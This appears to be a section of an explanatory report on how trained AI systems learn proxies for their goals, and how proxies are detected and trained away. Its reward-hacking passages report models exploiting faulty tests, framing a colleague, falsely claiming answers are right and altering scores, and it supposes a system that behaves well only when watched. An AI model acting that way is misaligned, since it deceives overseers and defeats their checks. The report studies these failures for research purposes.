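For each stage of training, the method adjusts the ten numbers in 100 small steps to increase

*p* + τ *h*(*p*)

Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of *p*, which is largest when *p* is one half. This term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and τ sets the term's strength. Each stage after the first starts from the numbers the previous stage ended with, so early goals can affect later ones.

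If a simulated stage runs long enough, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. The best fit to the data had a τ of 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43, and at that value the agent reaches a lone goal in about 81% of mazes. Training divides the increase needed to reach that value between the goal's colour and shape, according to how quickly each is learned. The fitted learning strengths are roughly 9 for a cross, 6 for a plus and 4.5 for red.

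In a simplified calculation that ignores feature confusion and starts every value at 0, training on a red cross has to add 1.43. The cross gets two-thirds of that because its strength is 9 out of a total of 13.5, and red gets the remaining 0.48. If the second goal is a red plus, red already supplies 0.48, so training only has to add 0.95, split between red and the plus.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of plus |
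|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Red plus only | 0.61 | 0 | 0.82 |

The second row shows the patterns that Brown and Young observed. The agent still values crosses, and compared with an agent trained on the red plus alone, it values red more and pluses less. The calculation also predicts that the agent would now prefer its old goal, the red cross (worth 1.84), to its new one, the red plus (1.43). Training on the plus raised the value of red, which the cross shares, and never gave the agent a reason to avoid crosses.

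Brown and Young compared their method with simpler alternatives. The error in this table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what the agents did, and 0 would be perfect.

| Prediction method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
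| Considers both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 | – |

The method closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between guessing and the directly fitted scores, using 57 settings shared across all 298 agents. Its error was almost the same, 0.153, on agents not used to choose the settings. It also worked on agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one. Predictions based on the last stage alone were much worse, so earlier training mattered. The order of the stages mattered less overall, though it had a large effect on some agents.

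The method identified the right favourite in 87.7% of pairs, a measure of how well an agent's training history predicts its choices. The figure for the agents' own scores, 89.7%, measures how consistent an agent is after testing. The method's figure drops to 79.0% if one ignores the games in which an agent reached neither object and compares only how often it reached each of the two.

These results come from one kind of maze, one network design and one training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit a goal such as "write honest code". Most of the test mazes had no right answer. An agent trained on a red cross could not be wrong to prefer a blue ring to a green circle, so the preferences show how goals carry over to new situations but not how often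 they go wrong.

Brown and Young ultimately want to understand advanced AI systems, which also go through several stages of training. Their results make it reasonable to suspect that early stages have lasting effects on such systems, but do not show what those effects are or how strong they are.

If the city retrained its dispatcher after buying the new vehicles, the program might likewise keep much of the weight it had learned to put on closeness. But each new call in which a closer unit is the wrong one to send would work like a maze with a distractor. In Brown and Young's equations, a distractor lowers the value of its own features, so these calls would reduce the weight on closeness and raise the weight on ability.

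### Reward hacking that spread

When language models learn to code by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from automatic tests. A model can earn it by writing code that works or by exploiting a fault in the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that had learned such exploits also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe the effect as strong and consistent, and list sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and faked compliance among the results.

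MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's own training tasks and model, which outsiders can't inspect. So Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They set programming problems whose scoring had three known faults. In one version, the instructions described the faults and told the model not to exploit them. In the other, the instructions didn't mention the faults, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them.

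All four models learned to exploit the faults in the first version under most training settings. In the second, only the two smaller-budget Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, did so. The wider misbehaviour was much less regular. Golechha and colleagues averaged its rate over six tests. The average was between 4.0% and 6.4% in the runs they identified as the worst of the first version, and between 5.7% and 12.8% in the second version for the models that had learned to cheat.

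Most of the highest average misbehaviour score came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. It misbehaved in only a few per cent of trials in the other tests. The comparison model from the same family, trained in the same way but with the faults removed, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. The invented documents alone raised the misbehaviour score of two models before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions from the first version, the largest model's score fell.

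Yudelson and Ivanov left out the invented documents. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of coding tasks with faulty scoring, and let them discover the faults. Both models learned to cheat, and cheated more often on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. But their scores on the six tests of wider misbehaviour stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. Both models can become broadly misaligned, though, when researchers train them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think the invented documents may have taught the earlier models to associate cheating with a malicious character.

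In all three studies, the scoring rewarded cheating, so the cheating itself is specification gaming. The spread to other misbehaviour is harder to classify. The feedback in the coding tasks did not cover framing a colleague, so the models, like the agents in the mazes, had applied something they learned in training to a situation that training had not included. But they learned it from flawed feedback, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback.

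The results also can't show what the models had learned, because a model would have earned the same reward on the coding tasks whether it had learned to exploit faulty tests, to get a high score by any means, or to act like a badly behaved AI. The different outcomes in the three studies suggest that the model, the documents and the training settings all affect which of these a model learns, but the studies changed several of these factors at once.

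### IBM's training games

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four experiments that its researchers presented in 2026. The researchers trained language models in simple games with a deliberate flaw, and the models learned to exploit the flaw in nearly every case.

| Game | What the models learned | Was the feedback correct? |
|---|---|---|
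| Answer harmful and harmless requests written in different styles | To be safe in one style and unsafe in the other | Depends on how the unsafe answers were scored |
| Answer questions and report whether the answers are right, with rare audits | To claim that every answer is right | No, because unaudited false claims earned reward |
| Summarise a text, scored by word overlap | To match words at the expense of useful summaries | No, because overlap is not quality |
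| Submit code in a file that also contains a score | To change the score | No, because the altered score counted |

Suppose that in the audit game, a false claim to be right earns 1 point if it isn't audited and loses 4 points if it is, while admitting a mistake earns 0. If the researchers audit 10% of answers, a false claim earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, so training favours it. At 20%, a false claim earns 0 on average, and above 20%, admitting the mistake earns more.

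IBM Research presents the findings as a problem that can arise even if designers specify the reward correctly. Whether that is true of these games depends on what counts as the reward. The designers of the audit game may have meant to reward honest reports, but the model trained on points that rewarded false claims. Its false claims are therefore specification gaming by the definitions used for the dispatcher.

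The game with two writing styles could be an exception, but IBM's account is consistent with two explanations. The researchers may have rewarded unsafe answers to informal requests, in which case the feedback was wrong. Or their feedback on harmful requests may have been correct but covered only those written in a formal style. A model that learned "refuse formal requests" from that feedback would have misgeneralised in the same way as the agent that ran past the coin.

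IBM Research also reports that after learning one exploit, a model could apply it to new tasks and found other exploits faster. Training a second model on the first model's output made the second model cheat more. The article gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear.

### Doing the task or satisfying the scorer

A model that has only learned to exploit particular faults should behave well where those faults are missing, while one that has learned to satisfy whatever is scoring it would look for new faults. To tell the two apart, researchers need tasks where honest work and a high score call for different actions, and where the exploits from training don't work. A literature search found no 2026 experiment designed mainly for this purpose, though Yudelson and Ivanov's tests come closest.

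Cheating rose sharply in tasks that resembled the training or made the scoring obvious, but much less in other tasks. The researchers reasoned that a general drive towards reward would have made the models cheat more in every task with a score to gain. In one maze task, the model could exploit the file that calculated its reward. It rarely looked for the file, but exploited it the few times it found it. In other new tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

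Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without a general aim of getting reward. The evidence fits almost as well with models that aimed for reward but were poor at searching for ways to get it, especially since training had slightly penalised long answers. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more consistent reward-seeking. A model's failure to find a fault also doesn't show that it was doing the task for its own sake.

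In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS often worked on the problem and then wrote a line such as "let's cheat", so its reasoning at least distinguished the honest solution from the one that would score. Kimi cheated without writing anything like this.

Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also added an emphatic instruction never to cheat. The reward dropped while the model briefly obeyed, then rose again as it went back to cheating. The scorer rewarded behaviour that the designers had explicitly forbidden, and training reinforced that behaviour. We can infer little from this about what the model would do once cheating was no longer rewarded.

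### Are these staged correlations?

The main objection to the experiments in simulated worlds is that researchers created the correlation and then broke it. An agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end unsurprisingly learned to run right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts that goal misgeneralisation can occur when the test data differ greatly from the training data, but finds no evidence in these experiments that it occurs in more realistic settings, and calls the evidence so far "reasonably speculative".

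The objection is right that nobody can tell from CoinRun how often a real system will learn a proxy, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own examples. Moving the coin in 2% of levels also removed much of the problem in CoinRun. However, not all the proxies depended on a perfect correlation. Collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests, and agents kept going to the corner of the maze after the researchers had weakened its link with the cheese. The researchers who trained the partner-following agent were not looking for this failure. Real training data also contain accidental correlations, such as the one between rulers and diagnoses in the skin-lesion photographs.

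The review also points out that the experiments show only how the agents behaved, not what goals they had internally. But it argues that if a capable system acts as though it has the wrong goal, the people affected are no better off for learning that its internal workings are better described some other way.

It also argues that a system whose goals generalise very badly may lose its skills too, in which case nobody would deploy it. This would protect a city only if the loss of skill showed up before deployment, but the closest-idle dispatcher gets 99.5% of calls right until the new vehicles arrive.

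*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that goal misgeneralisation should be treated separately from other failures on new data because the usual remedies can backfire. Its example is a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and judging how good those results are. Improving the predictions makes the system more competent, but if its judgement of what is good is biased, it becomes better at reaching the wrong outcome.

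Better travel-time estimates could lead the dispatcher to make fewer errors overall but more errors on calls that need a specialised unit. Suppose poor estimates cause it to send the second-closest unit in 10% of calls, and that this happens to be the right unit in every distinguishing call, where the closest unit is the wrong one. With 3,000 distinguishing calls in 10,000, it sends the wrong unit in 2,700 of those and in 700 of the rest, or 3,400 in total. Perfect estimates would remove the 700 errors but add 300 in the distinguishing calls, bringing the total to 3,000. If distinguishing calls made up more than half of all calls, better estimates would increase the total number of errors.

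## Finding a proxy before and after deployment

Developers usually check a trained program with a *held-out test*. They set some past cases aside, train the program on the rest and score it on the cases they set aside. Suppose the city sets aside 500 of its 10,000 calls at random. The sample contains 2.5 distinguishing calls on average. About 8% of samples contain none, and on those the closest-idle rule scores 100%. The rule averages 99.5% over all samples, and two or three mistakes in 500 look like the ordinary errors of a good program.

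A larger sample would only measure the 99.5% more precisely. That score correctly predicts how the program will do on more calls like the old ones. To find the proxy, the city needs calls in which the closest unit is not the most suitable one, and it has to look for them or build them.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a *matched-pair test*, a tester gives the program two records that differ in one respect and compares its choices. Suppose a caller has a psychiatric emergency and two units are free, one with a crisis team and one with an ordinary crew. The tester can vary which unit is closer and which has the crisis team, making four versions of the call.

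| | Unit 1 carries the crisis team | Unit 2 carries the crisis team |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 is closer | Right choice: unit 1. Closest-idle rule: unit 1 | Right choice: unit 2. Closest-idle rule: unit 1 |
| Unit 2 is closer | Right choice: unit 1. Closest-idle rule: unit 2 | Right choice: unit 2. Closest-idle rule: unit 2 |

Swapping the crews changes the right choice, but the closest-idle rule still chooses as it did before. The rule's choice does change when the distances are swapped, even though the right choice stays the same.

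A real program may fall between the two. Suppose the tester builds 100 calls of this kind, and the program sends unit 1 in 98% of them when it is closer and has the crisis team, 90% when it is only closer, 12% when it only has the crisis team, and 3% when neither is true. Being closer then raises unit 1's share by 86 or 87 percentage points, and having the crisis team raises it by 8 or 9. Distance should have no influence in these calls, but it has about ten times as much as the crisis team.

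A program that always sent the crisis team would also pass this test. The tester therefore needs to include calls that either crew can treat, such as minor falls, where the program should send whichever crew is closer.

Researchers test image models the same way. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) varied how strongly a label correlated with an irrelevant attribute in training, then tested models on balanced sets that included every combination of the two. The models had to outline objects and name them. Some drew plausible outlines but labeled the object as a similar class, an error that scoring only the outlines would miss.

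Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used matched pairs to calculate a *spurious score* in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images that a model did not assign to a given class, added only the suspected shortcut, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and counted how often the model switched to that class. For the dispatcher, a tester could take calls where the farther unit can't help, move that unit next door to the caller, and count how often the program switches to it.

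These tests work only if someone already suspects that distance is the proxy. The edited record must also be one that could occur. If the city's records include travel times and the tester changes only the distance, the two values may conflict, and the program's choice may differ from the one it would make on a live call.

### Scores for each kind of call

Splitting the test score by kind of call doesn't require invented records. The closest-idle rule scores 100% on ordinary calls and 0% on distinguishing calls. A split like this exposed the hair-colour network's poor results on blond men, but the researchers already knew which group to check.

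Without that knowledge, the city would probably split its calls by a routine category, such as type of complaint. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 calls are psychiatric and include 30 of the 50 distinguishing calls. The closest-idle rule scores 94% on psychiatric calls and 99.8% on the rest. A manager would see the gap but might conclude that psychiatric calls are harder. If the distinguishing calls were spread evenly over the city, a split by district would not reveal a gap.

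Trying every combination of facts doesn't solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no facts about a call make 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten calls in each on average, and some of those groups would score badly by chance. Even the right group can be too small. If a held-out sample contains three distinguishing calls, a program that gets such calls right 50% of the time would get all three wrong one time in eight.

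Software can do part of the search. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for misleading cues in models that handle both images and text. It uses an object detector to score how strongly each image shows a suspected cue, then tests the model with yes-or-no questions about images with high and low scores. When the cue was strong, models more often reported things that were not there. However, the choice of detector affects which images count as high or low. One detector gave high scores to many images, while another scored most of them near zero. A related approach for agents and dispatchers is to search for cases with high regret, which the next section covers with the training methods.

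### Retraining with a different seed

Because of underspecification, copies of a program that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unusual cases, as the copies of ResNet-50 did. A city could train several copies of its dispatcher this way and compare their choices on the same unusual calls, without having to label the calls. If two copies disagree on 30% of the calls, at least one copy is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and the worse copy is wrong on at least 15% of all the calls.

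Jiang and colleagues (2021) used the rate of disagreement as an estimate of the error. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that this estimate differed from the actual error by about 5 percentage points on newly collected photographs of familiar objects, 18 points on Amazon reviews and 24 points on digits from other sources.

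Looking for disagreement between copies can't reveal a mistake they all share. After 100 steps of training on the city's record, every copy of the two-weight dispatcher whose weights started near zero sends the closest unit. These copies agree on every call, including the 30% they all get wrong after the new vehicles arrive.

### Reading the policy

An engineer could find the two-weight dispatcher's fault by reading its weights, without test calls. After 100 steps, its closeness weight is about nine times its ability weight, so it prefers a closer unit even if that unit can't help. Most trained programs have far too many weights to check this way, but some researchers train policies that people can read.

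*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method for training agents whose whole policy is a *decision tree*. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes, and each branch ends in an action. After pruning, the trees averaged about 50 questions and actions combined.

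Marton and colleagues trained a decision-tree agent in a small grid world where it had to avoid lava and reach a goal. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained little more than two rules. It kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it did not step into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava in its way. The researchers concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task, then confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, after which the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but an engineer would have had to think of that test to discover the failure.

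This single case comes from a grid world built to test for misgeneralisation, so the researchers knew what to look for. Marton and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, although an agent that gets stuck is not clearly pursuing any goal with skill. The case is still good evidence that a readable policy can reveal a fault that perfect scores don't show. A dispatcher's tree that compared distances but had no test for crews would be just as easy to diagnose. A tree that had memorised the 50 exceptions would need extra branches for them.

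Readable policies can perform worse than neural networks. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, the SYMPOL tree averaged a reward of −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. The common alternative, a tree that copies a trained network, can perform even worse. In a pendulum-balancing task, the network averaged −191, the SYMPOL tree −323, and the copied trees −854 or −1,251, depending on their size. The SYMPOL tree was also the policy that the agent actually used. A tree helps only if its inputs mean something to people, as distance and crew do but a single pixel of an X-ray does not.

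### Explanations after the fact

Engineers often use tools that explain individual decisions of programs that nobody can read. Adebayo and colleagues tested three types. *Feature attribution* highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. *Concept activation* measures how much the output depends on a user-defined concept. *Training-point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a decision.

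Researchers added a shortcut to the training images for one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers then compared models that relied on the shortcut (spurious score above 0.85) with models that did not (below 0.1). When they knew which tag to look for, attributions usually highlighted it. But attributions also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, so an engineer could have rejected a sound model. The explanation methods struggled with the blurred background, and none reliably exposed a shortcut that the tester did not already suspect.

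In a further study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a model before. The median rating for models with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. Only the group that received both concept scores and a warning about possible shortcuts clearly rejected these models, with a median rating of 2.

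*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of models that have a shortcut with those of models that don't. If they differ, the explanations contain information about the shortcut. A city with a single program can't make this comparison because it has no model without the shortcut.

When both of the dispatcher's free units can help, distance is the right reason to choose between them, so an attribution for an ordinary call would highlight distance whether the program had learned the closest-idle rule or the better one. Explanations would be useful mainly on calls where the two rules choose different units, and a tester who already has such calls can simply check whether the program sends the right unit.

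### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A city could try to catch the calls on which the proxy might fail, instead of looking for the proxy itself. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the program's confidence, assuming it will be low on anything new. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the program's internal representation.

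Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither quantity measures whether an input is new. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They also trained a classifier on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder datasets.

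The closest-idle dispatcher has the same weakness. After 100 steps, the two-weight version is 98.7% confident on ordinary calls and 98.0% confident on distinguishing ones. An alarm triggered by confidence below 90% would not go off when the program sent the wrong unit. A distance-based alarm would also fail if the program had learned to ignore crews, because its internal representations of two calls that differ only in the crew would be almost identical.

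New combinations of familiar features, such as those that follow the cardiac crew's move across town, are especially hard to catch. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing image detectors are ineffective on inputs made of valid parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. The paper's method splits an image into parts and checks whether they fit together, and it improved results on both coarse and fine distinctions. A version for dispatch would have to learn which crews normally wait in which districts.

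Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to detect when they resemble the training data in some misleading respect. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes these inputs from other unfamiliar ones. A boat would be harder to detect, for example, on the kind of lake that usually appears behind waterbirds in the training data.

Recent detectors still do not reliably recognize unfamiliar inputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports average AUROCs of about 0.77 to 0.81 for ten image detectors over six collections of unfamiliar images, with false-positive rates between 75% and 82%. One of the simplest, which uses only the model's highest class probability, was within two points of the best AUROC.

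A simple program that flags unknown codes and empty fields, without machine learning, would catch some changes that these detectors miss. Crisis teams would presumably have a crew code that never appeared in training, and the remote stroke specialist has no ward. The program would also flag many harmless changes, such as a new street name, and it would not detect the cardiac crew's move.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

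A detector evaluates one input at a time, while other methods estimate a program's accuracy over a whole batch of new, unlabelled cases. Garg and colleagues proposed one called *average thresholded confidence*, or ATC. It uses labelled cases from the old setting to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the program's error rate on those cases. ATC then estimates the error rate on the new cases as the share that fall below the same threshold.

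The method predicts the error exactly for the two-weight dispatcher after 100 steps. The program is wrong on 0.5% of old calls, so the confidence threshold falls between 98.0% and 98.7%, with the distinguishing calls below it. After the new vehicles arrive, 30% of calls fall below the threshold, which matches the true error. The threshold can separate the two kinds of call only because the program gives ability a small weight. If that weight were zero, the program would be equally confident on both. In a real program, confidence would also vary with how much closer one unit was, which could easily hide a difference of 0.7 points.

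Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. The guarantee holds only if the classifier gives the reliable feature positive weight, so it does not cover a program that has learned only the proxy. In their experiments, the estimates were usually within 6 percentage points of the true accuracy. For new varieties of familiar categories, such as breeds missing from the training photographs, even the better version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points.

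Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy from how often different networks agree. They found that for many shifts, plotting each network's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data gives a straight line. The rate at which pairs of networks agree follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of old cases agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of old cases agree on 88% of new ones. Each point on the old data is then worth 1.6 points on the new, so a network with 93% accuracy on the old data should get about 84.8% on the new. (The real method rescales the figures first.)

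When the plotted points lay close to a line, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. For images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, the points were more scattered and the estimates were worse. A user can detect this problem without labels because the agreement rates scatter too. But if all the networks had learned the closest-idle rule, they would agree on every call before and after the shift, and nothing in the plot would look wrong.

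A larger evaluation suggests that shared shortcuts are a serious problem for such methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is exactly backwards. Each of the last three datasets in this table consists of a group for which a shortcut learned in training tends to fail.

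| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Two other methods scored between −0.79 and −0.96 on these three datasets, so anyone using them to choose a model would have tended to pick the worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were too confident about these groups. Models that had learned to link blond hair with women were often sure that blond men were not blond. The failure disappeared when the researchers tested five methods on groups without a strong misleading correlation. The methods are therefore least reliable when a model relies on a misleading correlation, which is the kind of fault a city with a closest-idle dispatcher would need to find.

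One remedy is to use a second model to check the first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, note that a performance estimate based only on a model's own outputs inherits the model's biases. They combine its predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measure how often the original model agrees with the combination. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods. A general model with information about what crisis teams do might give different answers from the dispatcher on psychiatric calls, although it could have shortcuts of its own.

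*Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide whether accuracy has fallen on new data, again with labels only from the old setting. It gives the city a clear decision, but no such test can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy on unlabelled data cannot be determined without some assumption about how the correct answers relate to the inputs. For example, any method that uses only the city's unlabelled records gives the same estimate before and after the antidote stops working, even though more patients then get the wrong unit.

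### Watching results after release

Real outcomes, if they arrive, can show whether the system learned a proxy. If reviewers judged ten random calls after the new vehicles entered service, the chance that the closest-idle rule got all ten right would be about 3%. A slower change needs a larger sample. When the rule differs from the correct choice on only 2% of calls, a random sample of 100 would still include none of those calls about 13% of the time.

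A program can make many errors before reviews reveal them. If the city handles 1,000 calls a week and reviews take four weeks, the program sends about 1,200 wrong units before the first results arrive. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the same problem in business. A bank may learn only months later that a borrower has defaulted, and a company may learn of fraud only when a customer reports it. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the input data, but these changes are only weakly related to losses in performance.

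Recorded inputs can also change either because people's behavior has changed or because the recording has. Leest and colleagues use a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are losing interest, or because a software fault has replaced some of their activity with zeros. They tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. One gives more weight to old subscribers who resemble the new ones, which assumes that the subscribers have changed. The other matches new records to old subscribers and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed.

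| What happened | Error if the method assumes changed customers | Error if the method assumes changed recording |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity for half the records | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline separately, then reproducing both kinds of change on old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. If a city's records showed fewer specialised crews, the city would need to know whether the crews had left or a software update had stopped recording them.

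As with the selective labels in the training record, the city sees how a caller fared with the unit it sent, but never how the caller would have fared with another. Complaints don't fill this gap well, because a caller who got a fast but unsuitable crew may not know that a better one was free. The reviews therefore need to cover a random sample of calls, plus extra calls where the nearest units had different crews.

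Once somebody suspects a particular proxy, the city can also monitor it directly, without labels or delay, by recording how often the program sends the closest free unit. Under the better rule, that rate would drop from 99.5% to 70% when the new vehicles arrived. If it stayed at 100%, the program would be ignoring the new crews.

### What a passed test establishes

Suppose the dispatch program chooses correctly in 300 distinguishing calls drawn at random from some collection. A program that failed on 1% of that collection would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the city can be fairly confident that the true failure rate there is below 1%. The city learns little from this about other kinds of calls. If all 300 were psychiatric emergencies, the test would rule out the closest-idle rule for those calls, but the program might have learned "send crisis teams to psychiatric calls" and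 still send an ordinary ambulance to an overdose that needs an advanced medical unit.

The result also assumes that the program treats test calls like real ones. It might treat them differently, even by accident, because test records often have round distances or blank fields. In IBM's training games, language models learned to be safe in one style of writing and unsafe in another, so they would have passed a safety test written only in the safe style.

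A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves well because its designers might otherwise shut it down. Such a system has the same reason to behave well in testing as in training. If it can tell every test from real use, more test scores will not expose it.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise. A city could mix test calls with real ones and record the dispatch program's choices without sending anyone to the test calls. It could also train a separate classifier to tell test records from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the dispatch program might be able to tell them apart too, and the tests need to be more realistic. If it fails, the tests are harder to spot, but a stronger system might still detect a difference that the classifier missed.

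## Training methods that work against proxies

A city that finds its dispatcher follows the closest-idle rule can add training calls in which the closest unit is the wrong one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels removed much of the problem. But the city's record has only 50 such calls, and nobody knows which calls to add until someone notices the fault. Researchers have tried to make better use of a few distinguishing cases, to generate new ones, and to train systems without them.

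### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. By that measure the closest-idle rule looks good, because its average error is only 0.5%, although its error on distinguishing calls is 100%. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) divides the training cases into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

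minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among all groups g

Here θ stands for the program's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g.

For the two-weight dispatcher, giving ordinary and distinguishing calls equal total weight makes each distinguishing call count 199 times as much as an ordinary one. With both of its weights starting at zero, the program favours the right unit in both groups after two steps, compared with about 1,400 in ordinary training. Weight decay no longer interferes either. However strong the penalty, the best ability weight is twice the closeness weight, because that ratio makes the program equally confident about both kinds of call. However, a reviewer's mistake on a distinguishing call also counts 199 times as much.

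Large networks are harder to fix, because they can memorise the rare cases. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, telling blond hair from dark, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the sentence task, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test cases.

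| Task | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone barely helped on the hair-colour and sentence tasks. The networks had fitted nearly every training case, so little loss was left to reduce in any group. Stopping training early prevented this. On the two image tasks, ordinary training with early stopping did poorly on the rare group, while group DRO with early stopping did well on it. Much stronger weight decay also worked on the image tasks, but not on the sentence task. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

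More recent figures still show a clear benefit from group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 91.4% with group DRO and 74.9% with ordinary training on the birds. On hair colour, the accuracies are 88.9% and 46.9%.

These results depend on knowing which group each training case belongs to. A city that suspects closeness is the proxy can work out each case's group by checking whether the reviewers marked the closest unit. If the city doesn't suspect a particular proxy, experts have to label the groups, which *FairDropout* (2025) calls prohibitively expensive for large datasets.

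Some methods guess the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one, Just Train Twice, which trains a weak model and then gives extra weight to the cases that model got wrong. After 100 steps, the two-weight dispatcher gets exactly the 50 distinguishing calls wrong, so this method would find them without group labels. In a carelessly reviewed record, it would also pick out the reviewers' mistakes. Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose the final model, as in the comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

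Delzer and Bender tested several methods under conditions closer to the city's. In four of their five datasets, the rarest groups had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is a poor guide for choosing between models. Methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only a network's last layer on equal numbers of cases from each group.

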